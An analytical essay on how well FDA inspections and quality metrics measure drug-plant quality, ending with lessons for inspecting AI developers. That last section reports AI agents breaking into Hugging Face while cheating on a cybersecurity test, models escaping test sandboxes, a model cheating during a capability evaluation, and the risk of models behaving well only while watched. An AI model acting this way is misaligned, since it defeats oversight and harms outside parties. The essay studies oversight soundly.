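| 2019 | US | 14% | Eglovitch |
| 2019 | Outside the US | 9% | Eglovitch |
| 2025 | India | 8% | Vision IAS |
| 2025 | All countries | 13% | Vision IAS |
| Fiscal 2025 | All countries | 18% | FDA |

The 2017 figure is from the consultancy McKinsey, which counted 192 inspections in India that year, according to Citeline's *Signs Of Improving FDA Inspection Outcomes At Indian Sites*. If it is comparable with the others, Indian plants had already reached their 2025 level by 2017, and the decade doesn't show steady progress. If FDA made about 200 inspections in India in both 2015 and 2025, the OAI results fell from 24 to 16, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

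The 13% global figure for 2025 differs from the 18% in FDA's own quality report. The two figures may cover different kinds of inspection, or one may cover a calendar year and the other a fiscal year. A larger share of for-cause visits in other countries could also make India look better without any change in its factories.

One argument in India's favour is that inspections there became less predictable over the decade. If surprise visits find more violations, a stable or falling OAI share means that the plants themselves must have improved. The working paper on notice makes this argument stronger. Start from India's 12% in 2015 and suppose that every visit was then preannounced. Odds 3.5 times as high would mean that about 32% of surprise visits end in OAI. If 47% of the visits were a surprise, as at FDA's India office in fiscal 2025, the overall share would be

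0.47 × 32% + 0.53 × 12% ≈ 22%

But the reported share was 8%, which is hard to reconcile with the 250%. Either Indian plants improved a great deal, notice matters far less than the working paper suggests, or the figures describe different sets of inspections. Quoting both figures without noting this difficulty would be a mistake.

The improvement may also be limited to large companies. About 80% of the OAI results came from smaller firms, according to Vision IAS. A firm on import alert may drop out of routine inspections, so a country's average can rise because its worst plants no longer supply the American market.

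Other comparisons found the opposite. FDA Law Blog found that selected types of drug inspection in India and China led to higher rates of both OAI and VAI over nine years. FDA said in 2025 that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance notice. That figure appears to cover food and other products as well as medicines. In 2019, American drug plants did worse than foreign ones (see table), but the American plants usually had no advance notice. As long as FDA gives notice in one country and not in another, we can't tell from the raw shares which country has better factories.

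Inspection results also depend on which inspectors FDA sends. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found that 16 FDA inspectors had together carried out more than 325 inspections in India and reported problems in every one. Other inspectors rarely reported any problems in India or China between January 2014 and April 2024, according to Deccan Herald.

Luck is unlikely to explain why these 16 inspectors found problems on every visit. They averaged about 20 visits each. In fiscal 2025, 78% of FDA's drug inspections ended in VAI or OAI, and at that rate an inspector has a 0.7% chance of finding problems 20 times in a row. FDA may have sent these 16 to plants it already distrusted. But the pattern fits what Macher and colleagues found about American investigators, and it means a country's OAI share can change when a few strict or lenient inspectors join or leave the foreign teams.

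### Heparin and plants that FDA doesn't know about

Advance notice matters only if FDA inspects the plant at all. In 2008, American patients died after receiving contaminated heparin, a blood thinner. Published counts of the deaths differ widely. FDA had never inspected the plant in Changzhou, China, that made the active ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name.

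The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance that the standard tests of the time couldn't distinguish from heparin. It probably entered the supply before the raw material reached Changzhou, since heparin comes from pig intestines and passes through several suppliers. An inspection of the plant might have missed it. But investigators could have checked whether the plant knew its suppliers and tested what they sent. A plant that did neither would have been a poor choice to make an injectable drug.

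FDA's list of plants has improved since then, but it still has gaps. GAO reported in 2022 that about 40% of the inspections assigned to FDA's China office in fiscal 2017 and 2018 were for plants that weren't subject to inspection. The office began phoning newly registered plants to ask whether they shipped drugs to the US, and by fiscal 2019 the share was under 10%.

Plants missing from the list are harder to find. A Chinese factory may sell an ingredient to a German firm, which turns it into an over-the-counter medicine and ships that to the US. The Chinese factory is subject to inspection, but its managers may not know that it has to register. FDA officials told GAO they believe the number of such plants is substantial, based on those they have found while inspecting others. These plants mainly supply ingredients for over-the-counter medicines and for drugs that pharmacies mix for individual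 patients. For prescription drugs that need approval, the application has to name the maker of the active ingredient.

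## FDA's attempt to measure plant quality beyond pass or fail

Inspections put most plants in the same group. In fiscal 2024, 98% of results in Europe, 93% in China and 87% in India were NAI or VAI, the two better classes, according to RAPS. A plant in either class has met a legal minimum. FDA concedes in *Quality Metrics for Drug Manufacturing* that meeting this minimum doesn't show whether a manufacturer is investing in improvements or can keep its processes under control.

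Take two hypothetical plants whose tablets must contain between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose. Both average exactly 100%, but the standard deviation is 1 percentage point at the first plant and 1.5 at the second. Engineers compare such processes with a capability index:

capability = distance from the average to the nearer limit / (3 × standard deviation)

The first plant scores 5/3 ≈ 1.67 and the second 5/4.5 ≈ 1.11. If doses follow a bell curve, the first makes less than one bad tablet per million and the second about 860. Both would pass nearly every batch test, and an investigator could reasonably give both an NAI. But if a worn machine shifts the average dose by one point, the first plant makes about 30 bad tablets per million and the second almost 4,000.

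FDA wanted every plant to regularly report data that would reveal differences in plant quality. It hoped to use the data to predict shortages, monitor plants between inspections, and inspect the most consistent plants less often.

### Three numbers for one plant

FDA settled on three rates in its 2016 draft guidance for manufacturers, *Submission of Quality Metrics Data*. The table applies them to one year at an invented plant.

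| Metric | Formula | Plant's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot acceptance rate | Batches accepted / batches started | 190 / 200 | 95% |
| Product quality complaint rate | Complaints / doses distributed | 100 / 50 million | 2 per million |
| Invalidated out-of-specification rate | Failed tests later invalidated / all failed tests | 10 / 40 | 25% |

The last metric is the rate at which a plant invalidates "out of specification" test results, which are results outside the limits set for the drug. The plant must investigate each one, and it invalidates the result if it concludes that the measurement went wrong and the drug was fine. FDA counts only tests used to release a batch and tests that check whether the drug lasts until its expiry date. A high rate can mean that the laboratory makes many mistakes or that it explains away real failures.

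FDA acknowledged that these metrics, even in combination, "do not definitively quantitate the quality of the establishment or its products".

### Better numbers without better drugs

The plant could raise its acceptance rate to 97.5% by releasing five borderline batches that it would previously have rejected, but patients would get worse drugs. It could also split batches, because FDA counts each subdivision as a separate lot. If the plant divided each of its 190 good batches in two and left the other 10 whole, it would report 380 accepted lots out of 390, or 97.4%.

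The plant could lower its complaint rate by shipping an extra 10 million tablets to distributors at the end of the year. FDA counts those as distributed, so the rate would fall from 2 to 1.7 per million before any patient had taken the extra tablets. Staff also have to decide what counts as a complaint. FDA's *Draft Guidance for Industry* (2016), a webinar on the metrics, gives the example of a grape-flavoured medicine. A customer's report that it "doesn't taste right" counts because something may be wrong with the drug, but a customer's preference for cherry doesn't. A firm that wanted a low rate could classify many ambiguous complaints as preferences.

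The invalidation rate can improve because manufacturing gets worse. If the plant has 20 more genuine failures, its rate falls from 25% (10/40) to 17% (10/60). If it fixes its process so that only 10 genuine failures remain, the rate rises to 50% (10/20). FDA also asked for the total number of tests, which would help an analyst notice this but wouldn't reveal failures that a laboratory never recorded.

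Inspectors would therefore still have to check the records behind the numbers. This is a problem for FDA's plan to reward good numbers with fewer inspections, because a firm that falsified its figures would also be less likely to get caught.

Honest plants can also look bad. FDA gives the example of a plant that installs more sensitive testing equipment and so finds more failures, even though the drugs it releases get better. FDA's remedy was to let plants explain their results in an optional 300-word comment.

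### Industry's objections and FDA's answers

FDA's first draft, in July 2015, proposed mandatory reporting for each product. The four main metrics were the three above and the share of annual product reviews that a plant completed on time. Three other metrics were optional. Manufacturers objected to the burden, the definitions and the legal basis.

The burden came partly from reporting by product. One firm may make a drug's active ingredient, another the tablets and a third the packaging, so someone has to combine their figures. FDA answered that plants already collect most of the data for their annual reviews. That is a good answer for a single plant, but several companies would still have to work out how to count things the same way. In its November 2016 revision, FDA dropped the fourth metric and the optional ones, let plants report for their own site, and made the first phase voluntary.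 ISPE's *FDA revised Quality Metrics Draft Guidance comments*, from a society of pharmaceutical engineers, welcomed these changes. *Quality metrics* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that industry still objected to the burden and cost.

The objection about comparability was stronger. RAPS quotes an industry complaint that "companies collect data and report it in different ways", a problem that also arose when Congress required firms to report production volumes. FDA's own drafts used different formulas for the acceptance rate. In 2015 it planned to use one minus the share of batches rejected, according to *FDA publishes Quality Metrics Guidance*. If the invented plant rejected 6 of its 200 batches and had 4 awaiting a decision, that formula gives 97%, while the 2016 formula gives 95%.

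Even with a single formula, similar plants can report different numbers. FDA's webinar describes a production line with six failed results. The plant reports one of them if it runs every test on the finished tablets, but two if it replaces one of those tests with a mid-production test. FDA responded to the objection with clearer definitions and worked examples, but companies said the definitions were still a problem.

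FDA cited as its legal authority the power to demand records, which it already uses against individual plants. It is less clear that this power also lets FDA require every plant to file statistics regularly. FDA postponed the question by making the first phase voluntary, but it intended to write a regulation for a mandatory programme afterwards (Federal Register, 2016).

### Why reporting never became a programme

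FDA recognised that making the programme voluntary could skew comparisons between plants, because the volunteers might not be typical. If most plants accept 96% of their batches but the volunteers accept 99%, an average plant that joins will look as if it has a problem.

To attract volunteers, FDA offered to count participation in their favour when it scheduled inspections and to publish a list of plants that reported. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Draft Quality Metrics Guidance, Version 2.0* (2016) notes that FDA suggested drugmakers, hospitals and purchasing groups could consult the list when choosing suppliers. The list could easily have misled them, because its "top tier" was for firms that supplied complete data on a product and the plants that made it. Firms qualified whatever the data showed, so one that rejected a fifth of its batches could have been included.

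FDA planned to start collecting data in January 2018. Companies asked for a trial first, and that June FDA announced two pilots. In one, FDA staff toured 14 plants to learn how each used its own metrics. In the other, firms presented their metrics programmes to FDA and could submit data through a trial version of the reporting portal. Both pilots were open only to plants that already had a metrics programme, so they couldn't show how plants without one would cope.

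FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Quality Metrics Reporting Program* (2022) reports that some rates exceeded 100%, because a plant may start a batch in one quarter and accept it in the next. If a plant starts 50 batches and accepts 42 in one quarter, then starts 40 and accepts 46 in the next, its acceptance rate goes from 84% to 115%. Other calculations required dividing by zero.

More seriously, FDA found that the acceptance and invalidation rates are uninformative because they vary too little over time or cover too little, and that they can signal problems that don't exist. A plant that makes 50 batches a quarter and normally accepts 98% of them will reject about one a quarter, but by chance it will reject three or more in about 8% of quarters. If FDA investigated every plant whose quarterly rate fell below 95%, it would investigate this one at least once in about 28% of years, even though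 nothing at the plant had changed. Participants advised against both metrics, and an FDA official admitted that some of the proposed measures were "not the best", according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Lauds St. Gallen's Findings On 10 Metrics For Ensuring Drug Quality* (2018).

In 2022 FDA proposed a looser scheme. Each plant would choose at least one metric in each of four areas (manufacturing performance, the quality system, the laboratory and the supply chain) and tell FDA how it calculated them. One plant might report how many of its processes have a capability index above 1.33, and another might report how many batches it made right the first time.

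This would make reporting easier, but FDA could no longer rank plants, because they would report different metrics. It could still follow each plant over time if the plant kept the same metrics. A firm might drop a metric just as it began to look bad, and FDA asked for comments on when plants should be allowed to switch.

FDA has gone no further with mandatory or general reporting. Its website still labels the 2016 guidance a draft that is "Not for implementation", and in August 2026 its metrics page still listed a June 2022 deadline for comments.

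### Do such metrics track how well a plant performs?

FDA had given no scientific evidence for its choice of three metrics, as American Pharmaceutical Review's *Shaping the Future of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Quality* points out. In 2016, FDA began funding research at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, which had compared drug plants' performance since 2004. The grant eventually ran for three years. The university's database covered more than 350 plants by then, according to MQ's *Increasing the effectiveness of the quality system by promoting the quality culture*.

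The researchers used plants' operating figures to score how well their quality systems worked. Friedli (2021), who led the work, lists figures on rejected batches, scrap, unplanned maintenance, supplier reliability and delivery to customers. Pink Sheet reports that plants that did well on 10 measures of "quality maturity" tended to have stronger quality systems, and those that did badly tended to have manufacturing problems.

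This is modest evidence that well-managed plants run more smoothly, but it doesn't show that raising a plant's maturity would improve its drugs, since a profitable plant can afford both good management and good machines. The benchmarking data are also self-reported, and a manager who exaggerates the plant's culture may exaggerate its performance too. The score isn't a fair test of FDA's acceptance rate either, because it already includes rejected batches.

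In *FDA Quality Metrics Research Final Report Year 2*, Friedli, Köhler and colleagues (2018) put their model to a tougher test, checking it against firms' internal compliance findings and public FDA inspection outcomes. The University of St.Gallen's *FDA Quality Metrics Research* calls this the first link between the model's operating figures and measures of compliance. In the third year, the team tried to predict compliance from such data.

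Inspection outcomes are a better measure than self-reports because they come from outside the firm. But orderly procedures improve a plant's results on both inspections and maturity surveys, so a plant could do well on both even if its procedures did little to improve its drugs. Comparing the survey results with laboratory tests of the plants' drugs would avoid this problem.

The researchers also have close ties to the industry. The University of St.Gallen says that all five of the largest drug companies take part in its exchange platforms and that it has carried out improvement projects for pharmaceutical firms. These ties give the university access to data that outsiders lack, but also an interest in showing that better management is worthwhile.

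### Scoring management instead

The pilots showed that numbers alone don't capture a plant's quality culture. FDA's drug division, CDER, now sends people to judge it under a voluntary programme called quality management maturity (QMM). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Announces Third Year of Voluntary Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Prototype Assessment* (2026) describes QMM as a spin-off of the metrics programme. FDA hopes QMM will encourage manufacturers to go beyond the legal minimum, which they have little market incentive to do.

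Assessors examine five practice areas:

- management's commitment to quality;
- business continuity, or how well the plant can keep supplying its drugs;
- the quality system, where it goes beyond the rules;
- technical excellence, including how the plant handles data and new technology;
- the engagement and empowerment of employees.

They ask standard questions and rate the answers on five levels. Twum gives the example of how a plant uses risk management in its decisions. At level 1 the plant doesn't consider risk, at level 2 it considers risk inconsistently, and at level 3 it does so systematically for the drugs it sells. At level 4 it does so throughout a product's life, and at level 5 it has also optimised the process. A plant needs to back up its answers with evidence to get full credit.

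Three people carry out each assessment, which takes up to five days. The plant then receives its scores, with two or three strengths and two or three possible improvements in each area. FDA encourages the plant to choose at least one improvement and meets its managers about three and six months after the assessment to discuss progress.

Eglovitch (2026), in *QMM*, says that FDA used independent third parties as assessors in the first round. According to FDA's notice for the third round, the assessors will be CDER staff, not the agency's inspectors. Keeping inspectors out should make managers more willing to admit weaknesses. Similarly, FDA's policy is that inspectors don't read firms' internal audits at routine inspections, so that firms will audit themselves candidly.

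### The first nine plants

FDA assessed nine plants in 2024: four on site, one remotely and four both ways. It published the plants' scores but not their names. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other five columns.

| Plant | Management | Continuity | Quality system | Technical | Employees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| B | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
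| C | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| D | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| E | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| F | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| G | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| H | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| I | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Eglovitch reports that companies needed a clean FDA inspection record to take part. Plants G and E had therefore both satisfied the agency's inspectors, yet their averages differ by more than two points. FDA wanted to measure differences like this, which an inspection class can't show.

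The five areas may not measure five different things, though, because a plant that did well in one usually did well in all of them. The plants' averages range from 2.4 to 4.6, while the averages for the areas range only from 3.6 (the quality system and technical excellence) to 4.1 (employees). Good management could plausibly raise every score, but assessors who liked a plant might also have rated it generously throughout. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

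The more detailed scores vary more. Plant F received 4.8 for both technology and knowledge management, but only 3.2 for the quality of its data practices. These scores are probably more useful to its managers than the average.

FDA concluded that the tool could distinguish between plants, but that some of the rating scales needed simplifying because assessors had scored inconsistently. The team of three was supposed to limit this inconsistency, and FDA says it monitored and resolved differences between assessors. But agreement within a team doesn't show that another team would have reached the same score. If two teams typically differed by half a point, plants C and D would be indistinguishable, while G would still be clearly below E. FDA could measure how much teams differ by having two of them assess the same plants separately, but it doesn't appear to have published such a test.

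A second round with a revised tool began in September 2025 and was due to end in April 2026. In February 2026, FDA invited up to nine more plants to volunteer for a third round.

### Has anyone checked the scores against recalls or shortages?

FDA does not appear to have published any comparison of QMM scores with later recalls, shortages or laboratory results. The lessons Twum lists from the first round concern whether the tool could tell plants apart and whether plant managers found its advice useful. Managers could find the advice useful without their plants shipping fewer defective batches.

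Nine plants are far too few for such a check. At the fiscal 2024 recall rate, nine typical plants would together have one recall every two years. If the lower-scoring half of all plants had twice as many recalls as the other half, FDA would need to follow about 430 plants for three years to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by the same calculation as for a trial of inspections.

Recall counts could also mislead, because a plant with mature quality management may catch more of its own defects and so recall more products. Unexpected supply interruptions might be a better outcome to study, especially since reliable supply is one of the programme's main aims. Researchers would have to count them plant by plant, because FDA's shortage list omits interruptions that other manufacturers make up for.

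The evidence is also limited because FDA can choose only from plants that volunteer. FDA says it tries to select participants that reflect the diversity of the industry, and the first nine included makers of generics and brand-name drugs and a contract laboratory. Confident firms have an obvious reason to volunteer, but two of the nine plants averaged less than 3, so some weaker plants evidently volunteer too, perhaps because they want the advice. Without scores from plants that didn't volunteer, nobody can say whether the nine plants' average of 3.8 is above or below the norm.

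The third round is open only to plants with an NAI or VAI classification that have had at least one routine inspection. That suits a programme about going beyond the minimum, but it excludes the plants where a low score would be most likely to come before a serious failure. A study of volunteers alone could therefore make the scores look less predictive than they are.

### Should buyers see the ratings?

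In 2019 a federal task force on drug shortages recommended a rating system for plants, and in 2022 FDA proposed to create one. If hospitals could see that plant E scored 4.6 and plant G scored 2.4, they might pay more for E's drugs, which would give G a reason to improve.

Publication would also change how plants behave during an assessment. FDA sends them a questionnaire beforehand, and they choose which experts will answer. A plant that wants free advice has reason to use that time to find its weaknesses, but it would have more reason to rehearse if a large contract depended on the score. The law firm Arnold & Porter already warns manufacturers that a poor assessment could become public under freedom-of-information law or attract closer scrutiny from FDA.

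Some in the industry doubt that the programme is heading in the right direction. Pink Sheet's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers For Next* reports that they say there are newer, better ways to predict quality and reliability. They may be right, but those methods also need to be tested against later failures.

FDA could start by publishing a simpler measure, such as the share of orders each plant delivers in full and on time, one of the metrics it suggested in 2022. This is a poor measure of whether the tablets are good, but it would help hospitals that worry about shortages, and it would be hard to fake because a plant's customers know whether their orders arrived.

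## What the drug record implies for inspecting AI developers

The FDA has binding rules, the power to block products and decades of recorded failures to learn from, yet it is still unclear how much its inspections of drug plants improve medicines. People starting to inspect AI developers have much less to work with. Inspecting a drug plant can improve drugs only if several other conditions hold, such as that the rules target real causes of defects and that the regulator will punish an important supplier. For AI, some of these conditions hold much better than others.

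### Who examines AI developers now

Outside scrutiny of AI has mostly meant testing models, which is like testing tablets rather than inspecting the factory. Before the developer Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, 10 business days of remote access for capability tests. METR (2026) notes that this work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with the thresholds in its own policies. An inspection of the company would cover that compliance, along with its records, staff and controls.

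Illinois is the first US state to require such checks. SB 315, signed in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). From January 2028, these large developers must have an independent auditor check each year whether they follow their published safety framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from trusting developers' documents to verifying them.

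California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026 but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says developers need not use one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The other law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from then on, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Illinois's audits will start a year before California's registry is due.

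The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers focus more on documents and the model itself, including its source code, than on visits to the developer.

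At the federal level, the US has only a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

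Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. At Anthropic, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the firm's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

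OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for six weeks, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models. The AI commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. On that description, these projects are closer to product testing than to a factory inspection.

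### Why inspect the firm as well as the model?

Regulators inspect drug factories largely because each new batch could be defective. Copies of an AI model are identical, so inspecting AI developers needs a different justification.

Tests of a model can easily miss rare failures, just as sterility tests of vials can. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing it. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 1,000 times a day.

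A model can also do harm before its developer releases it, so a check just before release can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue more broadly for regulating the largest developers as companies. They argue that rules triggered by a property of one model, such as the computing power used to train it, age quickly as methods change, and that some risks come from a firm's activities as a whole. METR already partly works this way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies, and METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically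 whether or not a company is about to release a model.

Published comparisons between AI and FDA mostly concern how the agency approves drugs, not how it inspects plants. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends FDA-style oversight for the most capable models, which would require developers to show that a model is safe. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stresses that FDA's rules make firms produce information about their products. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful because the product a regulator would approve is hard to define and the possible harms are very uncertain.

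Inspecting firms avoids the first problem Carpenter and Ezell raise, since an inspector only needs to know which company to visit. It doesn't avoid the second, because someone still has to decide what the inspector should look for.

### Is there a standard tied to known causes of failure?

The FDA tells drugmakers to test every container of certain ingredients because toxic substitutes have repeatedly killed patients. Nobody can yet write an equivalent rule for most of the serious risks from AI. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, says in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) that even the developers seem unable to reliably predict or control how their systems behave.

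Illinois gets around this by having auditors check each developer against its own framework. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) lists what the framework must describe, including how the firm sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. But the developer decides how strict to be, so it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Suppose one developer promises to review all suspicious actions by its models and reviews 90%, while another promises to review half and reviews 60%. The first fails its audit and the second passes, although the first is more careful.

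Critics and supporters of audits both see the lack of a standard as a weakness. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who welcomed the California laws, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. California's SB 813 at least requires working groups, which include engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

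But some AI failures have obvious causes. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems. An auditor can check whether a test environment is sealed off, which passwords the model can reach and whether anyone reads the alerts, without knowing why a model tried to get out. A standard based on such incidents would be worth having now. It would do little about less familiar dangers, such as a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. The drug rules have the same limitation, since inspectors checked the valsartan plant for years without anyone testing for the contaminant.

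### Can inspectors see normal practice?

Weeks of notice let a drug plant clean up before an inspection, and AI developers have even more control over what outsiders see. Apollo's assessors at OpenAI can't read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

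OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Those are fair points about a pilot, but the restriction on conversations is still serious. Ranbaxy's former manager could tell FDA much more about the company's fraud than FDA inspectors had found in the records. An employee with similar knowledge may not come forward if the employer hears about it first. Illinois's law will require large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels, but only from 2028.

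Unlike a tablet, an AI model can also distort the results of its own test. When METR (2026) tried to measure the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. An evaluator therefore has to question the model's behaviour during testing as well as the firm's honesty.

AI developers do most of their work on computers, which can keep a record of it. An evaluator can read what an AI agent did months earlier if the company kept the logs and hands them over, whereas a drug inspector can't go back and watch how a plant filled its vials. This makes it harder for a firm to follow good practices only during inspections, because it would have to hide or change months of records.

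Inspectors may not have time to read all of those records themselves. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More days on site would help, but someone would still have to check the agents' conclusions.

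### Does better access outweigh familiarity?

Embedded evaluators can learn far more than visitors, but they may also become less critical. In the medical device study, FDA's inspection results largely lost their predictive value when the same investigator returned. An embedded evaluator is like an investigator who returns every day, and also shares an office with the people under review.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners and rotating staff, while six people can't audit a leading AI developer. His company may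 benefit from more security work, but he is probably right that six people will have to leave a lot unread.

For now, access probably matters more than familiarity. An FDA investigator already knows how a tablet factory works, whereas an outsider at an AI developer may need weeks to understand how the firm trains its models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks on its first assessment inside Anthropic. It interviewed staff and saw test scores for every model the company had built, including three that were better than anything the public had seen. A visitor who had only a week and could speak only to approved contacts would have learned much less.

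The device study is also weak evidence about embedding evaluators at AI developers, because its investigators made separate visits to an established industry instead of staying on site.

Rotation could reduce the risk without giving up much access. If METR replaced two of its six people each year, each would stay for three years and the team would always include four who knew the company. Developers' fear of leaks makes rotation harder. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from also working at another. With so few developers and qualified evaluators, such rules could leave the same people in place for years.

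Evaluators may also hope to work for the company they are assessing. California's AB 1405 forbids registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the official summary of the final law does not include this restriction.

### Do findings compel correction?

Plants that receive FDA's worst rating seem to become more reliable, at least in borderline cases. FDA can block the products of plants that don't improve, whereas METR's main power over Anthropic is to publish what it thinks.

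METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In its August report, Anthropic said its models had not crossed an early-warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. At that point, Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

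On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). Days later, Anthropic released a new model and again said the threshold had not been crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic couldn't say this with confidence after METR's report.

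Anthropic's position is easier to defend than that suggests. METR's range extends well below the threshold, and METR attributes only about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If research is going twice as fast, a simple reading is that AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast, just under the threshold. But an early warning is meant to trigger precautions while there is still doubt. Anthropic chose the threshold, decides whether it has crossed it, and would bear the burden of the precautions. An FDA investigator's finding at least goes to someone outside the plant, who can act on it even if the plant disagrees.

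Public criticism has some force. Anthropic kept working with METR after METR harshly reviewed the February report. It later gave METR much deeper access and gave up any veto over its findings, which a company that wanted only praise would be unlikely to do.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR is allowed to say what kinds of evidence are missing, but if it and Anthropic disagree, the public has to decide largely based on which of them it trusts.

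Illinois will add a penalty of up to $3 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. That is about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest developer subject to audits, but 0.006% for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, so a single fine is unlikely to change an expensive decision. What the attorney general knows also depends on the audit reports. National Law Review says the state receives them in full, while Hunton appears to say it receives redacted summaries. The European Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal is much closer to an FDA import ban than the Illinois fine is.

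### Will a regulator act against a firm it depends on?

FDA has exempted drugs from its import bans because it feared shortages. Governments may depend on AI developers just as much, for economic growth, their own computer systems and an advantage over rival countries. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the White House's terms for the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A government with that attitude is unlikely to shut down a leading developer over an audit finding.

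Yet delaying a new AI model does less harm to people than banning an old drug. Some cancer patients went untreated when they couldn't get cisplatin, but if a regulator holds back a new model, people can keep using the previous one. The regulator would lose much of this advantage once hospitals or power companies came to rely on the model. It could therefore act most easily before release, much as FDA can withhold approval from a new drug more easily than it can stop sales of an existing one.

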